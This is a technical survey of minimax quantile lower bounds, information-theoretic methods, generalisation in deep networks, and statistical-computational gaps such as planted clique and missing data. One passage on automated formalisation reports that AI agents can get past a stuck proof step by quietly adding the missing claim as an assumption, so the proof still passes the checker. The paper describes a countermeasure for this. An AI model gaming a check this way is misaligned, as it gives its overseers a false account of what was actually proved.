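Ma and colleagues therefore study the minimax quantile, the smallest threshold that some estimator's loss stays below with probability at least 1 − δ on every problem in the class. For estimating the mean of a distribution with variance at most σ², the sample mean attains the minimax risk of σ²/n. The risk therefore gives no reason to prefer the median of means, whereas the quantile does.

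The quantile can also be finite when the risk is not. Suppose an adversary replaces each measurement with junk with probability ε = 0.001. All 1,000 measurements are junk with probability 10^(−3,000), but since the junk can be arbitrarily large, that is enough to make the minimax risk infinite. The minimax quantile is of the order of

d/n + ε + log(1/δ)/n

for noise of variance 1 in each direction, provided that ε is below about 1/300 and δ is not exponentially small in n.

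To prove lower bounds, Ma and colleagues use a slightly different quantity, the smallest threshold r for which the best possible worst-case probability of a loss above r is at most δ. They show that it equals the minimax quantile at all but countably many values of δ. A lower bound of r therefore only requires showing that every estimator has a loss above r with probability greater than δ on some problem.

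Their version of Le Cam's lemma follows directly. If the total variation distance between two candidates' data distributions is below 1 − 2δ, every test between them has an average error above δ, so the minimax quantile is at least the loss at half the distance between the candidates. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the condition holds whenever

KL < log(1/(4δ(1 − δ)))

With Pinsker's inequality, which gives no information once KL reaches 2, the bound would never show the growth with log(1/δ).

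Their version of Fano's lemma uses M candidates. Suppose the average KL divergence to some reference, plus log(2 − 1/M), is at most (1 − ε) log M, where ε now stands for the guaranteed error. Then for every δ below ε, the minimax quantile is at least the loss at half the smallest distance between two candidates. This bound doesn't grow as δ shrinks. In their examples, Fano's lemma or Assouad's method gives the part of the bound that depends on the dimension, and Le Cam's lemma gives the part that depends on the confidence level.

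For Gaussian data, the two parts add up to

(total variance)/n + (largest variance in any direction) × log(1/δ)/n

up to constants. The sample mean attains this at every confidence level without knowing δ. With 100 means of equal variance, the second term overtakes the first only when δ is around e^(−100). If the loss is instead the largest error among the 100 means, the order is √(log(d/δ)/n), and the confidence level starts to dominate once δ is below 1/d, or 1 percent.

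The constants are again very loose. At δ = 0.05, the explicit lower bound in Ma and colleagues is about 0.00008 for the laboratory and the upper bound is 0.21, while the sample mean's actual 95 percent quantile is 0.124. Much of the looseness comes from converting an Assouad bound on the average loss into a statement about probabilities.

The conversion works because the candidates lie in a bounded set, so the relevant loss is bounded too. A bounded loss with a large average must often be large. For the Gaussian problem, this argument works only for δ up to 1/15. To extend it to 1/4, the proof combines estimates from several independent datasets, which makes the final constant 144 times smaller. El Hanchi, Maddison and Erdogdu (2024) used a Bayesian argument to find an exact, though less explicit, expression for the quantile.

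### The Neyman–Pearson bound

Esposito (2026), in *Minimax Quantile Bounds via Information Measures*, starts from the comparison with ghost data but postpones every approximation. Choose a prior and a loss threshold ρ, and let g be the largest prior probability that a single fixed answer has a loss below ρ. On ghost data, every learner succeeds with probability at most g. The learner's success is an event involving the truth and the dataset, so its probability on real data can't exceed the largest that any such event could have:

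success probability ≤ max { P(A) : Q(A) ≤ g }

Here P and Q are the joint distributions of the truth and the data in the real and the ghost experiment. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best event A contains the pairs where the ratio of P's density to Q's is highest. If the right-hand side is below 1 − δ, the minimax quantile is at least ρ. We can choose the ghost distribution of the data to minimize the right-hand side.

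Fano's and Le Cam's methods follow by replacing this exact maximum with the weaker bounds that KL divergence and total variation place on it, as in the earlier comparison with ghost data. Esposito also recovers both lemmas of Ma and colleagues, with a slightly sharper condition for the Fano version.

The Neyman–Pearson bound is tight in the laboratory example. With a uniform prior over a very large ball, the density ratio is highest where the sample mean is closest to the truth, so the best event is that their squared distance is below ρ. The probability of this event is exactly the sample mean's probability of success. No estimator can therefore have a worst-case 95 percent quantile below 0.124, the value the sample mean achieves.

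For any fixed δ, Fano's inequality with the same prior gives no useful bound once the ball's radius R is large enough. The data then carry about 100 log R units of information, while the inequality requires less than about 100(1 − δ) log R. Esposito proves the corresponding result for a matrix-estimation problem.

Another approximation, Maximal Leakage, still works. It is the logarithm of an integral over all datasets of the highest density that any truth under the prior gives to each one. The success probability is at most g times the exponential of this quantity, and the growing and shrinking powers of R cancel. For the laboratory, the result is

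success probability ≤ (500ρ)⁵⁰/50!

so every estimator has a loss above 0.038 at least half the time on some problem. The true median is 0.099.

The gap between Fano's inequality and the truth can be much wider than a constant. Suppose there are M counters, each recording a random number of events with a Poisson distribution of mean λ, and one unknown counter has one extra event. The best learner picks the counter with the highest count. Esposito shows that its probability of success is the expected highest count, in the absence of the extra event, divided by λM. For large M this is approximately

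log M / (λM log log M)

Fano's inequality gives only a bound of order 1/log M. For a million counters with λ = 1, the numbers are:

| Method | Success probability at most |
|---|---|
| Fano | 9.2% |
| Second moment of the density ratio | 0.14% |
| Exact value | 0.0009% |

Fano's inequality depends on the average log density ratio, which is only 0.57 units here, but success depends on the rare occasions when the counter with the extra event also has an exceptionally high count. Bounds based on a fixed power p of the ratio are of order M^(−1+1/p), which is still too large. Esposito gets the right order by replacing the power with a function that grows at the same rate as high Poisson counts become rare.

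No replacement for KL is best for every problem. Maximal Leakage gives the exact value for the counters, and for other symmetric problems in which the learner must name the truth exactly. But its bound can be trivial when near misses count as successes. Suppose d hidden bits reach the learner through noise that flips half of them with probability 5 percent and the rest with probability 25 percent, and the learner succeeds if at most 5 percent of its answers are wrong. For large d, the best success probability falls roughly as e^(−0.054d). A bound based on a well-chosen power of the density ratio gives e^(−0.044d), but the Maximal Leakage bound stays at 1.

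### Interactive learners and tail averages

*Risk Level Dependent Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2025) extends the high-probability lemmas to learners that choose their data. Its example is a two-armed bandit with noise of variance 1. The loss is the regret, the total shortfall in mean reward compared with always pulling the better arm.

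1. In one model, the first arm's mean is higher than the second's by a gap G. In the other model, the arms are swapped.
2. Every pull is wrong under exactly one model, so over T pulls the regrets under the two models add up to GT. For any sequence of pulls, at least one of them is GT/2 or more.
3. Each pull has a KL divergence of G²/2 between the models, whichever arm the learner chooses. The total is G²T/2.
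4. Making G as large as the KL condition allows gives a regret quantile of at least √(½T log(1/(4δ(1 − δ)))).

Over 10,000 pulls, the threshold is about 91 for δ = 0.05 and 166 for δ = 0.001. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) adds a bound for K arms that grows like √(KT log(1/δ)). It also covers learners that see only data privatised with Gaussian noise, which acts like a larger noise variance. If privacy doubles the variance, the lower bound on squared error in estimating a mean doubles, and the two-armed regret bound grows by a factor of √2.

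A quantile doesn't show how large the loss is beyond the threshold. Risk managers measure this with the conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. It is never smaller than the corresponding quantile, so every lower bound on a quantile also applies to it. In their generalisation of Fano's inequality, Bongole and colleagues bound the conditional value at risk directly, for losses between 0 and B, averaging over a prior instead of taking the worst truth.

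Their argument compares real with ghost data, scoring each by how far the loss exceeds a threshold. With Pinsker's inequality, it shows that the tail average is at most B√(I/2)/α lower on real data than on ghost data, where I is the information the data carry about the truth. For the worst 5 percent of cases (α = 0.05), this maximum gap is 0.2B when I = 0.0002. When I = 0.01 it exceeds B, so the bound gives no information.

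## Worst-case problems, real data and computing limits

Even a bound with exact constants can mislead about a real task. It describes the hardest problem in a class, and the real task may be much easier. It also places no limit on the learner's computing time, so the accuracy it permits may be impossible to achieve in a practical amount of time.

### Networks that can fit random labels

When a network has far more weights than training examples, VC bounds allow error rates close to random guessing. Suppose a class of networks can label 1.6 million points in every possible way, and the learner sees 50,000 examples. If the inputs are uniform over those points and coin flips decide the labels, about 97 percent of the points remain unseen. Every learner is wrong on half of those on average, which gives an error rate of about 48 percent.

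Yet networks of this size often work well. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier with 1.6 million weights on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. It labelled every training image correctly and 86 percent of new ones. The usual precautions against overfitting, such as penalising large weights, raised this only to 89 percent. When they trained the same network on random labels instead, it still fitted every training label, but its accuracy on new images was 10 percent, the same as guessing.

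Both runs used the same network and the same images. A guarantee that depends only on the network's size and the number of examples must hold for both runs, so it has to allow for an error rate of 90 percent.

The random labels reproduce the hard case in the proof of the lower bound, and there the bound was right, since no learner could have beaten 10 percent accuracy. The experiment is therefore a poor reason to ignore worst-case bounds, although some researchers take it as one. The network must have succeeded on the true labels because they have some regularity and the learner favours regularity of that kind. An explanation of why large networks generalise has to identify both the regularity and the learner's preference for it. An explanation based only on the network and its training algorithm would also predict success on random labels.

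The bound also gives a minimum amount of prior knowledge. If the 100 rare points in the earlier classification problem have a total probability of 4 percent, a learner with an error rate of 1 percent needs at least 19 bits of information about their labels. A hundred examples include four rare points on average, so they supply at most 4 bits. A learner that reaches this error rate with 100 examples must have had the other 15 bits as prior knowledge.

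Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that older theory already explains the contrast if it favours simple classifiers instead of treating all of them alike. Before seeing the data, assign each classifier a binary description, such that no description is the beginning of another. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between training and test error is then at most

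√((b log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (2n))

for every classifier, where b is the length of its description in bits. With 50,000 examples and 99 percent confidence, a classifier with a 5,000-bit description has a gap of at most 19 percentage points, however many weights it has. A classifier that fits 50,000 random labels from ten categories needs about 166,000 bits on average, and the bound then exceeds 100 percent. One formula thus gives a guarantee in the first case and none in the second.

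The formula doesn't explain why training finds classifiers with short descriptions, or why real labels allow them. Recent results on neural networks answer parts of these questions under explicit assumptions. Henry and colleagues showed that learning needs fewer examples than the network's size suggests if a small transformer can represent the true function. Liang and colleagues showed that gradient descent's preference for flat minima is not enough on its own when the inputs have many dimensions.

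### Knowledge from earlier data

Pretraining on other data is one source of prior knowledge. Suppose earlier studies have given the laboratory the Gaussian prior with variance 0.001 for each mean, which is as informative as 1,000 samples. After a single new sample, the posterior mean has a risk of 0.0999, compared with 100 for the sample mean, which ignores the earlier studies.

The benefit depends on how closely the old and new problems are related. Suppose each true mean is 0.3 away from the prior's centre. With one new sample, the squared error of the posterior mean is about 9, far below the sample mean's 100. With 1,000 new samples it is 2.3, which is 23 times the sample mean's error.

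*Hedging on the Frontier* (Wegel, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for a learner who must choose among trained models. The learner knows every model's error on several benchmarks and has a few examples of a new task. If the benchmarks are unrelated to the task, their results generally do not reduce the number of examples needed. The paper therefore assumes "weak monotonicity", meaning that a model at least as good as another on every benchmark is also at least as good on the new task.

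If one model is best on every benchmark, the learner can choose it without any new examples. Usually there are trade-offs, and the learner has to search the Pareto frontier, the models that no other model beats on one benchmark without doing worse on another. One model can represent others with similar benchmark results.

For example, suppose there are two benchmarks, and the frontier is a straight line from errors of 10 and 30 percent to errors of 30 and 10 percent. Ten evenly spaced models are enough to come within one percentage point of every frontier model on both benchmarks. If the error on the new task is a weighted average of the two benchmark errors, considering only these ten models raises the error by at most one point. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,300 examples are enough to pick a model within nine points of the best of the ten, with 95 percent confidence. This number does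 not depend on how many parameters the models have.

Real benchmarks satisfy the assumption only approximately. Wegel and colleagues tested it on two public collections of results for language models and vision-language models. Violations were usually small, but for some combinations of benchmarks and target task the best model may lie off the frontier. When benchmarks are added, fewer models beat others on all of them, so the assumption is easier to satisfy and more models tend to remain on the frontier. The theory also assumes the benchmark errors are known exactly.

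### Comparing a problem with its neighbours

Another response to the worst-case objection is to prove a bound for the problem at hand. No positive bound can hold at a single truth, so in the early 1970s Jaroslav Hájek and Lucien Le Cam compared a truth only with others so close to it that the data can barely separate them.

A coin example shows how much this can change a bound. The worst-case squared error in estimating a coin's probability p of heads from n = 10,000 flips is about 1/(4n) = 0.000025, a typical error of half a percentage point. This worst case occurs when the coin is fair. For a coin that lands heads 1 percent of the time, one can compare p = 0.010 only with its neighbour 0.011.

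1. For two nearby probabilities p and p + Δ, the KL divergence for n flips is about nΔ²/(2p(1 − p)). Here it is about 0.5.
2. The two-point method then gives a lower bound of p(1 − p)/(16n).
3. The local asymptotic minimax theorem of Hájek and Le Cam removes the factor of 16. For any estimator, take the largest value of n times its squared error over all probabilities within c/√n of p. As n grows, and then c, this value is at least p(1 − p) in the limit.

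For this coin the local bound is about 0.000001, which corresponds to a typical error of a tenth of a percentage point. The bound is 25 times smaller than the worst-case figure, and the observed frequency of heads attains it. For other smooth models with one parameter, p(1 − p) is replaced by 1/I, where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how quickly the distribution changes with the parameter. The KL divergence per sample between two distributions whose parameters differ by a small Δ is about IΔ²/2.

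The neighbouring coins are essential because an estimator can do very well on one coin by doing badly on others close to it. For example, an estimator might answer "1 percent" whenever the observed frequency is within half a percentage point of that value. It would almost always be exactly right for a coin that lands heads 1 percent of the time. But for a coin that lands heads 1.3 percent of the time, its squared error would be about seven times that of the observed frequency.

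The theorem requires the distribution to change smoothly with the parameter. A uniform distribution with an unknown centre violates this condition, and the error in estimating the centre falls faster than the theorem suggests. Such conditions are easy to get wrong in a proof. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*, used a team of AI agents to produce machine-checked proofs of several theorems in this area. They warn that an agent stuck on a step can add the missing claim as an extra assumption, and the proof will still pass the checker. One agent therefore compares every assumption with a textbook.

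The theorem on local bounds holds in the limit of many samples with a fixed number of parameters, so it does not describe a network with more weights than examples. A finite-sample version compares each problem with the single alternative that gives the largest two-point bound. Like any two-point bound, it misses the factor of the dimension, and there may be no single estimator that attains it on every problem.

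A local bound for a photograph classifier also requires choosing which alternative labellings count as neighbours. Including every labelling that agrees with the training data again gives a bound that implies accuracy no better than guessing on new images, while including only a few may give a bound close to zero. A local bound can reflect knowledge about which truths are plausible, but that knowledge must come from outside the bound.

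### Enough data, too little time

Learning theory often ignores the computation needed to find a good model. Yang and colleagues note that their result on how many examples a transformer needs leaves aside the computational problem of finding the best-fitting weights. A lower bound for all learners also applies to fast ones, but a fast learner may need far more data than the bound.

*Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) illustrates this with the planted clique problem. Among a million people, a fair coin flip decides whether each pair is linked. Then k people are chosen at random and all linked to one another, forming a clique. The task is to find those k people.

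The largest clique that arises by chance in a random network of n people has about 2 log₂ n members, which is 40 here. If k is clearly below 40, the planted clique is no larger than those that occur by chance, and no test can reliably detect it. If k is clearly above 40, checking every group of k people finds it, but there are about 10¹⁹² groups of even 40 people.

One fast method is to count each person's links. A person outside the clique has about 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500, and a member has about k/2 more. If k is 10,000, members stand out by ten standard deviations. If k is 1,000, they are only one standard deviation above average, like many people outside the clique. Better methods combine the weak evidence from many people. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, count small tree-like patterns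 of links and speed up the counting with fast matrix multiplication. The table applies the known rates to a million people, ignoring lower-order factors.

| Method | Smallest clique | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Search of all groups | about 40 | 10¹⁹² |
| Counting links | several thousand | 10¹² |
| Message passing (2015) | 607 | 10¹² |
| Kunisky and Mao | 332 | 10¹⁴ |
| Kunisky and Mao, slower version | 215 | 10¹⁷ |
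| Kunisky and Mao, still slower | 76 | 10²⁵ |

An older trick can find smaller cliques, but it takes longer. The algorithm guesses one member of the clique and keeps only the people linked to that person. This halves the network but keeps the whole clique, so the clique is now larger relative to the square root of the network's size. But a random guess is right only about once in √n attempts, so each reduction of the clique size by a factor of √2 multiplies the running time by about √n, or 1,000 here. No known algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning a fixed power of n, when k grows more slowly than √n.

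Sparse principal component analysis has a similar gap. Suppose a laboratory takes a million measurements from each patient, and a hidden factor raises the variance of one combination of k = 100 of them by a fraction β = 0.5. The laboratory wants to identify those 100 measurements.

1. A fast method looks at each measurement separately. The hidden factor raises its variance by only β/k, or 0.005. Detecting this among n measurements takes about k² log(n)/β² patients.
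2. A slow method looks at every group of 100 measurements and finds the combination with the highest variance. The correct group stands out by the full β. The random fluctuations over all groups are of order √(k log(n)/N) for N patients, so about k log(n)/β² patients are enough.

Ignoring constants, the slow method needs about 5,500 patients and the fast one about 550,000. The slow method would have to examine about 10⁴⁴² groups. Berthet and Rigollet showed in 2013, for a closely related model, that a fast test using far fewer samples would also detect planted cliques that no known fast algorithm can detect.

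The gap between exhaustive search and fast tests depends on the hidden pattern, and some patterns have no gap. Choi, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems*, consider a noisy measurement for every pair of people. Each measurement has variance 1, and its mean is zero except within the pattern. For a clique of 50 among 10,000 people, a search of all groups can detect a mean of about 0.14, while the best fast tests need a mean of about 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the pattern is a star, in which one person's measurements with everybody else have a raised mean, there is no gap, because a fast test can try all 10,000 possible centres.

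### Samples lost for unknown reasons

Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional estimation with missing data*, found a gap in a problem much like the laboratory's. Suppose a machine sometimes loses a whole sample. Each sample is safe with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise, an unknown mechanism determines whether it is lost, possibly depending on its values, so samples with high readings may disappear more often.

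The losses can make data with one vector of means look like data with another. If the two vectors are a distance ρ apart, the ratio of the two densities at a point x units from the centre, along the line between the vectors, is about e^(ρx). Selective loss can hide the difference wherever this ratio is below 1/(1 − ε), so only samples farther out than about log(1/(1 − ε))/ρ can reveal it, and Gaussian data rarely fall there.

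For ε = 1/2, the smallest possible distance between estimate and truth is, up to a constant,

0.69 / √log(1 + n/(2d))

This error is 0.52 with 1,000 samples of the 100 quantities and still 0.24 with a million. With complete data, the errors are 0.32 and 0.01.

For a fixed ε, an error of ρ takes roughly d × e^(1/ρ²) samples, but the estimator that achieves this is too slow to run in high dimensions. Verchand and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method, which needs roughly d^(1/ρ²) samples. For d = 100 and ρ = 1/2, the slow estimator needs about 5,500 samples and the polynomial-time method about 100 million, ignoring constants.

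The difference arises because the informative samples lie far out in an unknown direction. A slow estimator can examine every direction, but fast methods rely on averages of products of several measurements, and there are about d^m products of m measurements. The paper proves that several families of fast algorithms cannot do much better, including statistical-query algorithms, which can use the data only through approximate averages.

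Estimating the covariance matrix shows a similar computational gap, with fast methods needing roughly d^(1/ρ) samples. In linear regression, missing data still make estimation harder but create no such gap, even if which samples go missing depends on both their inputs and their outcomes. Minimising one simple convex function comes close to the lower bound in polynomial time when ε is small.

### The hardness assumptions in late 2026

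The gaps rest on conjectures about algorithms. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could find the largest clique in any network, so proving that planted clique is hard would also prove P ≠ NP. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. This result limits how efficiently additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a particular function of a matrix (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). It does not show that finding planted cliques is hard.

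Instead of proving that every fast algorithm fails, researchers often show that a broad family of algorithms fails. One popular family is tests that compute a low-degree polynomial of the data. For example, the number of triangles in a network is a polynomial of degree 3, because each triangle is a product of three links. Such tests provably fail to detect planted cliques much smaller than √n. In 2018, Samuel Hopkins conjectured that for a large class of symmetric, noisy problems, if low-degree polynomials fail, then every fast algorithm fails.

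This general conjecture is false. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version for somewhat slower algorithms, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted the polynomial-time version, with help from GPT models. Mao constructs random networks in which any set of up to about (log n)² links is distributed exactly like independent coin flips, so low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish them from purely random networks. But the links follow a hidden algebraic rule that a fast test can detect. The test multiplies links together, arranges the products in a matrix and computes its rank, which is lower than for a purely random network even after a small fixed fraction of the links has been replaced at random.

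It is still a theorem that low-degree tests fail on planted clique, but their failure is weaker evidence about other algorithms than it seemed. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude hidden algebraic structure of this kind, but nobody has yet found a natural condition that does so. The same caution applies to the low-degree part of the evidence for the missing-data gap and to the clique thresholds of Choi and colleagues, who present their computational limits as conjectural.

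In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted another well-known assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem takes time exponential in the number of variables. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the refutation does not make P equal to NP. It also does not by itself give a polynomial-time algorithm for planted clique, whose conjecture concerns random networks and running times far below exponential.

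In September 2026, Kunisky and Mao still knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for finding cliques whose size grows more slowly than √n, and they described the conjecture that none exists as widely believed. A new algorithm could refute the conjecture, which would also undermine the hardness results that depend on it, including those for sparse principal components. No algorithm could lower the limit of about 40 members in a network of a million people, because smaller cliques cannot be identified from the data.
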